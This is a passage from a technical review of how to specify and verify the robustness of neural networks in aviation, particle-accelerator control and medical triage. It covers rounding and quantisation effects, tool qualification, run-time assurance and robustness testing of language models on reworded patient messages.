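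The consortium studied three applications. One network transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong despite noise and different accents. Another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is a collision avoidance network for ACAS Xu that has to match the lookup table completely. Only the last target comes close to a specification of correct behaviour. A word error rate gives a wrong altitude the same weight as a wrong greeting, and the consortium warns that technical scores like these may not reflect what an application needs.

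In EASA's *MLEAP*, the consortium concludes that most robustness and stability properties can be verified only locally, except for some networks with few inputs. It rates three kinds of evidence as follows:

| Purpose | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training process | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained network | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
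| Exploring corner cases | For very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistical methods |
| Reachability | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Use at large scale | Needs people | Possible by sampling | Possible locally |

These ratings are general judgements, not test results. In one of them, the MLEAP consortium considers training algorithms probably still too large for formal methods, although the ForMuLA project had included the stability of the learning algorithm among its subjects. The consortium's favourable rating of statistical methods holds for random disturbances but not for the worst case.

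The consortium recommends combining methods, much as Airbus did for its stress model, and relying on field trials and expert judgement by themselves only where failures would have minor consequences. It advises developers to measure performance again on the final hardware and to repeat the checks whenever the requirements for the whole system change. It reports that formal and statistical methods proved helpful in several sectors and that EASA's stability and robustness objectives are workable, but it does not propose a pass mark for either objective.

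### Controllers at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has explored neural networks for controlling equipment around its accelerators. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes one for a cooling tower. The network imitates a conventional controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to choose its next action.

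CERN engineers checked, among other properties, whether the network can ever choose a fan speed within a certain range. This guards against a controller that never uses some speeds, however hot the water gets. The engineers asked a verifier to prove that no input leads to a speed in that range. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the controller passes, because the counterexample is an input that produces such a speed. A single counterexample is enough, even if that fan speed doesn't make sense for that input.

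The review doesn't give the size of this network or the results of the checks. It also mentions first steps towards verifying a network for radiation monitors, and a robustness study of a network that aligns collimators, which remove stray particles from a beam. The robustness study was still under way in 2025.

For a cooling tower, the more important requirement would be that the temperature never exceeds a limit. This is a reachability property, and most methods can prove such properties only for a fixed number of steps. If a controller acts once a minute, a proof over 60 steps covers one hour.

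To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always decreases until the system settles. Fink and colleagues say that finding one for a large network remains difficult. In their experience, general-purpose tools for checking software are also unsuitable for large networks.

Writing down the requirement takes several kinds of expertise. A safety engineer identifies the danger, a control engineer turns it into limits on temperature or speed, and a specialist in formal methods translates those limits into a format a verifier accepts. Fink and colleagues report that these experts often misunderstand one another, so they may have to repeat the process several times. Even a complete proof would not make the network an accepted safety device, because the current version of IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety systems.

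### Daedalean's traffic detection

The Swiss company Daedalean develops camera systems that help pilots land and spot other aircraft. It worked with EASA on two projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks, or CoDANN. The first, in 2019 and 2020, used visual landing guidance as its example and produced the development process on which EASA based its later guidance. The second ran until May 2021 and used visual traffic detection. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, January 2024 version) presents the second project's results.

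No table or formula defines the correct answer for every possible image a detector like this could receive, so the two projects rely on other evidence. Developers measure how well the network performs on images it did not see in training, and use statistical arguments to extend the result to new images. A monitor checks whether each new image resembles those covered by the developers' evidence. Conventional tracking software combines detections over time, so if the network misses an aircraft in one frame, the tracker can still estimate its position from earlier frames.

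Cima and colleagues also examine whether the performance measured on the development computer holds on the aircraft's computer. Their listed topics do not include a proven limit on how much a disturbance can change the detector's output. They state that their report creates no expectation of future approval, so EASA's participation in the project does not amount to regulatory certification.

Christensen and colleagues mention another aviation system, a runway sign classifier, whose developers showed that it could fit into conventional assurance processes up to level C. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns level A, the most critical level.

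### Comparing the cases

| Function | Network | Property | Method | Result | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 45 networks, 5 inputs each | Ten rules for certain encounters | Reluplex | Six proved, two refuted, two unfinished | Behaviour that the rules do not cover |
| Whole encounters | Small networks inspired by ACAS X | Aircraft never come too close | Verifiers and reachability | Proved for limited aircraft motion | Motion outside those limits |
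| Safety Nets | 49 networks, 3 or 4 inputs each | Same advice as the table | Check of every grid point | Holds by design | Points in between; the full ACAS X |
| Boeing collision avoidance | Size not stated | Turn away from close intruders | Marabou | One case proved, one refuted | Other encounters |
| Airbus stress prediction | 216 inputs, 81 outputs | Stable if loads change by 5% | Attack, relaxation, exact solver | About 45% of 1,000 points failed | Everywhere else |
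| Bearing life | Three convolutional networks | Local robustness and monotonicity | Formal and statistical methods | Demonstrated, no pass rate | Accuracy of the estimate |
| CERN cooling tower | Size not stated | Fan speeds are reachable | Verification | Not stated | Temperature over unlimited time |
| Daedalean traffic detection | Camera images; size not stated | Detection performance | Tests, monitoring and tracking | Approach described, no proof | Worst-case disturbances |

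The number of inputs largely explains how much of the input space a proof can cover. Researchers could check whole regions or every grid point when there were three to five inputs, but with 216 inputs, Airbus could get a definite result around almost any point it chose only by checking one neighbourhood at a time.

The vision cases from earlier sections show that verification can be hard even when the perturbation has few parameters. The wildfire detector's perturbation set had only four parameters, fewer than the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but most of its proofs did not finish. Durand and colleagues could certify few of their runway images, even with an exact formula for camera movement. A simple disturbance can change many pixels at once, and the verifier has to track all those changes through the network.

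A reference function determines what a successful proof means. Agreement with the ACAS table shows that the advice is right, as long as the table is right. A robustness proof for the bearing estimator or the wildfire detector shows only that the output is steady or stays above a threshold. However, a reference function did not make Airbus's stress model stable, and it does not help to cover 216 inputs.

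A network is often least needed where a reference function exists. Cofer says that in aviation generally, engineers already have conventional alternatives for simple functions and use a network to save memory or computing time. Networks offer the most in vision, but they are also hardest to verify there, because they are large and nobody can write down exactly what they should do. Cofer therefore suggests starting either with functions whose failure has minor consequences or with networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs. He thinks the second group could eventually qualify for even the most critical functions, but he explicitly excludes networks that process images.

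## Does a proof about the model hold for the deployed system?

A proof about a trained network doesn't automatically hold for the product that contains it, because the proof is about a mathematical function and the product runs a program on a particular processor, with other software before and after the network. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) distinguish the trained model from the component, which also includes the routines that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. They ask for evidence about the model, its conversion into an executable program, and its integration into the aircraft.

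Preprocessing alone can make input changes larger than the proof covers. Suppose engineers have proved that the landing camera's estimate stays within tolerance if each pixel changes by up to 0.004. If the camera software doubles the contrast before the network receives the image, sensor noise of 0.004 becomes 0.008, which the proof does not cover. The engineers can avoid this by including the contrast step in the function they verify.

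### Rounding

Most proofs assume that the network calculates with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Processors usually work in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format) and rounds after every operation. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

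The order of the additions therefore affects the result, and different processors and software libraries add in different orders.

Rounding can make even a simple property fail. In exact arithmetic, the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use instead of ReLU, never falls as $x$ rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic, raising $x$ from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999. A proof of monotonicity that assumes real numbers therefore does not hold for the program that runs.

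Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that robustness proofs can fail in the same way. They took 64 images, adjusted their brightness until a complete verifier could only just prove robustness, and ran the networks with five implementations of the same calculation. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. Although the weights were identical, the number of failures ranged from 8 in 64 cases for one implementation to 32 for another.

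Verifiers round their own calculations too. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited this rounding to design networks that a complete verifier reported as robust although counterexamples existed. The verifier made this mistake with all three optimisation solvers they tried. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

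These failures matter most when an attacker is trying to make the proof fail. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested the formally verified certifier mentioned in the first section, which calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. For three networks with ordinary training, a search at the usual radii found no false certificates. The only false certificates Murray found for these networks in 32-bit arithmetic had radii of about two millionths or less.

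The result changed when Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. The altered digit classifier still had 98.3% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. A company that trains its own network has little reason to fear this, but an authority or a manufacturer that accepts a network from a supplier can't assume that nobody has tampered with the weights.

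### Tools that allow for rounding

Murray reports that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume real arithmetic. PyRAT rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding in its own calculations can't push the true value outside the bounds. This does not by itself account for rounding that occurs when the network runs.

Murray's own method adds an allowance for the network's rounding to the usual check. If the top score leads another by a margin $m$, and the difference between those scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, the certifier requires

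$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ bounds the combined rounding error in the margin at the original input and at any perturbed input within the radius $\varepsilon$. With $m = 0.5$ and $L\varepsilon = 0.3$, the certificate is valid if rounding can account for less than 0.2. Raising $L$ instead would not work, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The table compares certified accuracy with and without this allowance. GPUPoly, an older verifier, also allows for rounding, but Murray tested it on a different perturbation set, so the two tools' percentages are not directly comparable.

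| Network | Murray, assuming real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, assuming real numbers | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |

The 32-bit figures for GPUPoly overstate its performance because they come from a modified version that counts only part of the rounding error. Neither tool loses any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither can certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because many AI processors use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and power.

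A more direct approach is to verify the program itself. General-purpose software verifiers can in principle account for every rounding step, but Manino and colleagues found them unready for neural networks. They ran eight verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

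If a network has few enough inputs, engineers can avoid the problem by running every case on the flight computer itself, as they could with the grid points of a Safety Net.

### Quantisation and compilation

Engineers often shrink a network before installing it. One method, quantisation, stores the network's weights, and often its intermediate results, as small whole numbers multiplied by a scale factor. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 1 and its weights are stored in steps of 1/127. A weight of 0.012 is about 1.5 steps, which rounds to 2 steps, or about 0.0157. If a function adds up 10,000 inputs with weights of ±0.012, quantisation raises its L-infinity Lipschitz constant from 120 to about 157. A proof that the original network's constant is at most 120 would therefore not hold for the quantised network in the product.

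Quantisation also has an advantage, because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers stay within the processor's range. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantising a network so that the verifier and the product do exactly the same calculation. The engineers then have to verify the quantised version.

They can also keep the original proof if it has some slack. Suppose a verifier proves that the landing camera's original network changes its estimate by at most 1.8 m, and the installed network $\hat f$ never differs from the original $f$ by more than $\eta$ on any covered input. Then

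$$|\hat f(x') - \hat f(x)| \le |f(x') - f(x)| + 2\eta.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.05 m, the installed network's estimate changes by at most 1.9 m, which meets the 2 m tolerance. But this result requires a limit on the difference between the two networks for every covered input, and comparing them on test images gives only the largest difference observed. Murray mentions verifiers that calculate such a limit for a quantised network, though they assume that both versions use real arithmetic.

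A compiler then turns the network into instructions for the processor. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) treats this as a chain of refinements, in which each version must satisfy the specification of the one before. The compiler might split a matrix multiplication into blocks, convert the blocks into operations on several numbers at once, and translate these into machine instructions. If every step is a valid refinement, the final program satisfies the original specification. But splitting a sum into blocks can change the order of the additions, so the specification has to allow for some rounding error.

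### The Safe ONNX group

To prove that a conversion is correct, engineers need an exact definition of the original network. Most exchange networks as ONNX files, which list operations such as matrix multiplication and the connections between them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a format for the properties that verifiers check, notes that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no complete mathematical definition of what a file computes. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) adds that the definitions of individual operations sometimes lack critical details. The set of operations also changes often. By 2023, it had gone through 18 versions, with 149 additions and 217 updates, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023).

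The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales, the French research institutes ONERA and CEA, and the Portuguese company Critical Software. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* called the group "still embryonic" in early 2025. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes some concrete results the group has produced since then.

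SONNX members write two specifications for each operation: a high-level one that gives its mathematical meaning and a low-level one that describes an implementation. They prove that the low-level specification refines the high-level one, then generate C code from the low-level one. They are doing the same for the whole network, with a high-level definition that permits several ways of executing the operations and a deterministic implementation that provably conforms to it.

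The resulting code is meant as a reference. Product engineers could run both this code and a faster, optimised version on the same inputs and investigate any difference in the outputs. This is still testing, so it can miss differences on other inputs, but it gives a much clearer standard of correctness than comparing two commercial programs. The code published with *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers only some of the operations that SONNX plans to include.

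### Checking the verifier's proof

Verifiers are large programs with bugs, as the contradictory results at VNN-COMP showed. Engineers can have a verifier write out its proof and check that proof with a much smaller program, so they don't have to trust the verifier itself.

For the small network from the section on verifiers, the verifier's proof that $y$ never exceeds 2.5 has three cases, which depend on the signs of $a_1$ and $a_2$. When both are positive, $y = 2x_1$, so the proof only needs to list the inequality $x_1 \le 1$ and the multiplier 2. The checker multiplies them to get $y \le 2$ and confirms that this bound is below 2.5. It checks the other two cases the same way, then confirms that the three cases cover every combination of signs. The verifier may have tried thousands of splits and slopes before it found this proof, but the checker needs none of the search code.

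*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) cites several works on such proofs for neural networks, the earliest from 2022. *TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. TorchLean can import bounds that another tool has calculated and confirm that they satisfy the necessary conditions. It also includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic, so it can represent both the ideal network and its rounded version.

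Proofs of difficult properties can be very long because they must cover every case the verifier considered. The checker establishes only that the proof fits the network and property it received. If someone translated the network wrongly or wrote the wrong property, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A similar gap remains in Murray's work, where the theorems have machine-checked proofs but the Python certifier that applies them does not.

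### Tool qualification under DO-330

Aviation has rules for deciding how far to trust a tool. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, describes how applicants qualify one, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its role. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the strictest, to 5, and depends on what an error in the tool could do:

| Role of the tool | Example | Level for the most critical software (A) | Level for software at C |
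|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the product | A program that converts the network into flight code | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
| It checks the product, and applicants use its result to justify skipping other work | A verifier whose proofs replace some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| It checks the product and could only miss an error | A verifier whose proofs replace nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

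At TQL-5, the applicant must define what the verifier has to do and show that it does so in the environment where the engineers use it. At TQL-4, the applicant also needs evidence of how the verifier's developers specified and checked it. Research teams rarely keep such records, and a verifier may depend on large mathematical libraries written by others. A new version of the verifier generally requires at least an assessment of what has changed.

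An applicant needs to qualify a tool only if nobody verifies its output by other means. The applicant could therefore use an independent checker to verify the verifier's output, and qualify only the checker. This is far more realistic because the checker is a few thousand lines of stable code, whereas the verifier changes for every competition. Similarly, applicants can avoid qualifying a conversion program to TQL-1 by verifying the code it produces, and SONNX's reference implementation could help with this.

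### The network inside a control loop

Reachability, one of the four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2, depends on the whole control loop as well as the network. Suppose the landing camera's network estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline once a second, with an error $e$ of up to 3 m. The autopilot moves the aircraft back by half the estimated distance, while wind pushes it by $w$, up to 0.5 m either way:

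$$p_{\text{next}} = p - \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e) + w = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}e + w$$

Closed-loop reachability analysis calculates every position that the aircraft could reach. If it starts within $h$ metres of the centreline, it is within $h/2 + 1.5 + 0.5$ metres a second later. Starting from 10 m, the limits are:

| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance from the centreline | 10 m | 7 m | 5.5 m | 4.75 m | 4.375 m |

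The calculation also shows that an aircraft within 5 m of the centreline is always within 4.5 m a second later, so it can never leave the 5 m band.

A network can meet its robustness requirement in this loop and still let the aircraft drift. If the network always estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline, no disturbance changes its output, but the autopilot never makes a correction. A steady wind then pushes the aircraft 10 m off course in 20 seconds. A network can also break its limit without causing harm. If a single estimate is wrong by 8 m while the aircraft is on the centreline, the aircraft moves at most 4.5 m away and then starts to return. If the aircraft is already 4 m from the centreline, the same error could take it out to 6.5 m.

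The example is easy because one formula links the estimate to the true position. Verifiers such as the one by Khalife and colleagues calculate the set of outputs that a network can produce for a given set of inputs. If an analyst combines that set with the set of possible positions without tracking which output belongs to which position, the bounds grow quickly. From 10 m, the estimate can be anything up to 13 m in either direction. If it is treated as independent of the position, it could move the aircraft a further 6.5 m outwards, and the bound on position grows to 17 m after one second and 27.5 m after two. Real tools have to preserve the link between position and estimate through every layer of the network and every time step. With a camera, they also need a model of the image at every position.

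### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and guarantee the system around it. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the system and hands control to a simple, verified backup before the network can cause an accident. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this arrangement for aircraft. The US Air Force has a similar system in its F-16 fighters, where a computer takes over from the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

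The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 20 m of the centreline during the approach, and the backup aborts the landing and climbs away. The aircraft drifts sideways at up to 2 m/s, the backup needs one second to take over, and it can then slow the drift by 0.5 m/s every second. The aircraft travels up to

$$2 \times 1 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 0.5} = 6 \text{ m}$$

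before the drift stops. If the monitor uses satellite navigation with an error of up to 3 m, it has to switch at a measured distance of 20 − 6 − 3 = 11 m.

This guarantee does not depend on the network. It holds even if the network receives an adversarial example, a compiler changes the network's output or engineers retrain it. The network can be any size, and engineers can develop the monitor and backup under existing standards. They need to describe the dangerous states, but no longer need to list every disturbance that could cause the network to make errors. Where a suitable monitor and backup exist, this is a stronger argument for the safety of the system than a robustness certificate covering 299 images. A more robust network still helps because it triggers the backup less often.

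But a suitable monitor may not exist. Near touchdown, where the limit is 5 m, the same calculation gives 5 − 6 − 3 = −4 m, so the backup would have to take over even when the aircraft is exactly on the centreline. Better satellite navigation would help, but if it were accurate enough to monitor the whole landing, the aircraft might not need the camera.

The problem is worse when the network's main job is perception. A monitor has to detect a pedestrian to notice that the network missed one, and nobody has a simple verified program that reliably detects pedestrians in images. A radar-based rule that brakes for any object ahead is simpler, but it would also stop the car for harmless debris. A safe backup can be equally hard to find. An aircraft can usually abandon a landing and try again, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash.

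### Input monitors and redundancy

An input monitor, like the one in Daedalean's projects, checks the image instead of the network's answer. Suppose it wrongly rejects one good image in 1,000. At 10 images per second, a two-minute approach produces 1,200 images. If the false alarms are independent and any alarm aborts the landing, the aircraft completes only $0.999^{1200} \approx 30\%$ of its approaches. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false aborts, but the monitor would react later and miss brief failures.

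Missed failures also limit the monitor's benefit. If the network fails on one image in 1,000 and the monitor catches 95% of those failures, one image in 20,000 still produces an undetected failure. Many input monitors are themselves neural networks or rely on a network's internal values, so an attacker may be able to fool both the monitor and the network with the same image.

Diverse redundancy uses two or more different systems for the same task. If each of two systems fails in one case in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together in one case in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both fail in about one case in 10,000. Two camera networks may well share failures, since adversarial examples for one often work on another and heavy fog obscures the view of both. A camera and a radar share fewer causes of failure. But when they disagree, the overall system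 needs either a rule for choosing between them or a safe action that doesn't depend on which is right.

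## Can such requirements apply to large language models?

A large language model is a neural network, usually a transformer with billions of parameters, that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Clinics already use such models to help answer patients' messages, and some patients ask the models directly whether to see a doctor. Extra spaces in a patient's message should not affect the model's answer, just as a warm room should not affect a scale's reading.

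### Patient messages

At MIT, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested four models, including GPT-4, on about 200 messages from a set of artificial cancer cases and a Reddit forum. They altered each message in nine ways and recorded whether the model told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get a test or referral. Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the team also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any rewording. These are some of the results for the decision to manage at home:

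| Change to the message | Additional decisions that changed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |
| All capitals | 5.4 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 |

The figures for typing errors and spaces are the most convincing because a simple program made those changes, whereas a language model rewrote the tone and might have altered the meaning. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the effect as 7 to 9% more advice to self-manage, but the paper's figures include changes in both directions. Switches towards self-management rose by about 4.6 points.

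Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which shows why accuracy is a poor measure of sensitivity. If a rewording makes five right decisions wrong and five wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same but ten patients get different advice.

A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the average physician (90.5%). The team then changed the patient's gender or tone. To exclude rewordings that might have altered the medical facts, they separately analysed the cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B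 and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

This comparison favours the physicians because it excludes cases where they changed their minds. The models' errors also tended towards unnecessary care, whereas rewording in the 2025 study often led to less care, so engineers can't assume that errors will tend towards caution.

### Are newer models steadier?

Early models could be extremely sensitive to the wording of an instruction. Llama-2-70B-chat, from 2023, scored 45 points higher with the best wording than with the worst, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

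Some of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions using 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates under a fixed scoring rule, but only 0.5 points when another language model judged the answers. Although the average was steady, people who checked a sample of answers found that 27% of questions were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others.

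Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two leading models from 2025 on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how much accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
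| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Six open models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | 7.1 to 9.4 points | 5.4 to 21.6 points | 0 to 1.2 points |

The two commercial models were much more robust to stray characters but not clearly more robust to typing errors. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its average loss under three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be random.

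There is less evidence on the models of late 2026. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies choices such as whether to protect a painting or a dog from rain. The results held up when another model reworded 262 of the prompts, but the paper cautions that other rewordings might have an effect. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program trained to find harmful paraphrases. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers to a single paraphrase, but still failed on the worst of several. For AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that sensitivity to superficial rewording varies widely between models. A buyer therefore has to test the particular model rather than assume it is robust because it is new.

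### Why the earlier definitions fit poorly

The earlier definitions of robustness rely on a distance between inputs, but no simple distance between texts captures whether they mean the same thing. For example, changing "50 mg" to "50 mcg" adds only one letter but divides the dose by a thousand, while "heart attack" means the same as "myocardial infarction" but shares no words with it. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and engineers could measure distances between those lists, but text is discrete, so most points between the lists for "mild" and "severe" do not correspond to any word.

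Programs that score the similarity of whole sentences can also miss important differences in meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. They instead counted two versions as equivalent only if each logically implied the other. Three networks applied this test, and at least two had to agree.

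The team started with 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical questions, using ten types of change, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing medical terms with everyday ones. After the logical test and checks by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 rewordings remained. These changed 7 to 17% of answers on average, depending on the model and the set of questions. All 16 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The team read the answers directly from the models' probabilities, so none of the changes came from random sampling.

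The tolerance is also hard to define, because a language model's output is open-ended. Two answers can differ in almost every word and recommend the same thing, or differ only in the word "not" and recommend opposite things. Comparing answers therefore requires first reducing each one to a decision. If another language model does this, its mistakes can look like changes in the advice.

The input also includes the rest of the conversation, such as the developer's instructions, earlier messages and the model's own replies. *Same Facts, Different Updates* compares how models allocate medical resources with and without their previous answer in the conversation. If each of ten earlier messages had three equivalent wordings, the same final question could follow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different conversations.

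### Certificates for text models

The strongest proofs for text concern small classifiers and lists of permitted substitute words. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues at Stanford used interval propagation to train and verify networks with a single convolutional or recurrent layer. The networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and a certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for every combination of listed substitutes. With four options per word, a 20-word sentence has about a trillion versions. Instead of checking each one, the method uses a range for each of the numbers that represent a word. Under attack, these networks classified 75% of reviews correctly, compared with 8% for networks trained in the ordinary way.

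The transformers with exact guarantees are also small. DeepT, a 2021 verifier from ETH Zurich, extended zonotopes to transformers with up to 12 layers, though these were much narrower than commercial ones. It could prove that a sentence keeps its label whichever combination of listed synonyms is substituted. The verification competition's tiny sentence classifiers take as input numbers that a separate network calculates from each sentence. A proof covers a box of these numbers, but some rewordings may fall outside it.

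Randomised smoothing can handle larger classifiers. RanMASK, a method from 2021, hides most of the words in a text at random, labels many such copies and takes a vote. Suppose each copy keeps each word with a probability of 10%, and someone replaces three words. A copy is affected only if it keeps at least one of the three, which has a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%.$$

A label with 80% of the votes therefore keeps at least 53%, whatever the new words are. Using RoBERTa, a model with about 125 million parameters, the method certified more than half of the texts in a set of news items against any five word replacements, apart from a small statistical risk. This guarantee may be useful for sorting news by topic, but it would be dangerous for medical messages, where replacing "denies" with "has" should often change the decision.

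For models with billions of parameters, the practical option is a statistical bound over a defined set of rewordings. Engineers can calculate one from the results of Alkaeed and colleagues. For about 20 of 100 diagnosis questions, at least one rewording changed whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered correctly. If these questions were a random sample of those a product would receive, engineers could be 95% confident that this happens for at most about 28% of such questions. The bound applies only to the ten types of rewording tested, as written by one program.

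Like a proof about a quantised network, the result also applies only to the tested version of the model, whose weights the team had compressed to 4 bits. At full precision, 12% of questions were affected instead of 20%.

### A specimen requirement

Suppose a general practice wants a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. The invented requirement below avoids open-ended answers and earlier conversation:

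| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Read one message in English from an adult patient and return "same day" or "routine" |
| Fixed parts | Model version, number format, settings and instructions; any change requires a new test |
| Rewordings | Typing errors in up to 5% of words; extra spaces; all lower case; everyday words for medical terms; anxious or colourful tone. A clinician confirms that the medical facts are unchanged |
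| Tolerance | The decision changes for at most 2% of reworded messages |
| Required response | Adding a listed danger sign, such as chest pain spreading to the arm, changes "routine" to "same day", and removing it changes the decision back |
| Evidence | 845 messages from different patients, each with one randomly chosen rewording, and at most ten changed decisions |
| Failure | In testing: change the model or narrow the task, then test on new messages. In service: a nurse reads any message outside the task |

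At a practice that receives 200 messages a day, a 2% rate means up to about four decisions a day would have been different if patients had worded their messages differently. As with the landing camera, the required response rules out a model that always gives the same answer, but accuracy needs a separate requirement.

The sample size depends on how many changed decisions the test allows. If it allows $c$ changes in $n$ messages, a model with a true rate of 2% should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

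$$\sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{\,n-k} \le 0.05$$

| Changed decisions allowed | Messages needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 3 | 386 | 46% |
| 10 | 845 | 77% |

A model twice as good as required would usually fail the smallest test, so the specimen uses 845 messages. A model with a true rate of 7%, like the best averages in Alkaeed and colleagues' tests, would change about 59 decisions and almost certainly fail. Checking the rewordings is feasible, since the clinician in their study reviewed about twice as many in three weeks.

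The 2% limit is an average over rewordings. If every message has ten possible rewordings, up to 20% of messages could have at least one that changes the decision. An authority could count a message as a failure if any of its ten rewordings changes the decision. The test would then take 9,295 runs of the model instead of 1,690, which is still practical.

Changing "same day" to "routine" is more dangerous than the reverse, so it should have a stricter limit. A limit of 0.5% would require testing 598 messages originally marked "same day" and finding no such change. None of these tests covers messages deliberately written to manipulate the model.

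### Language models in aviation and medicine

Aviation has no settled way to approve a language model for a safety-related function. According to Aviación al Día, EASA's NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative models, including language models, to a later extension. EASA's announcement of Issue 03 of the concept paper does not list language models among the techniques being added. An applicant would presumably have to agree on special terms with EASA.

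EASA's existing objectives would also be hard to meet with a general-purpose model from an outside supplier. The supplier may not disclose the training process that the applicant has to analyse, and nobody can show stability throughout an ODD that consists of "any text". Restricting the model to a narrow task, like the one in the specimen, solves only the second problem.

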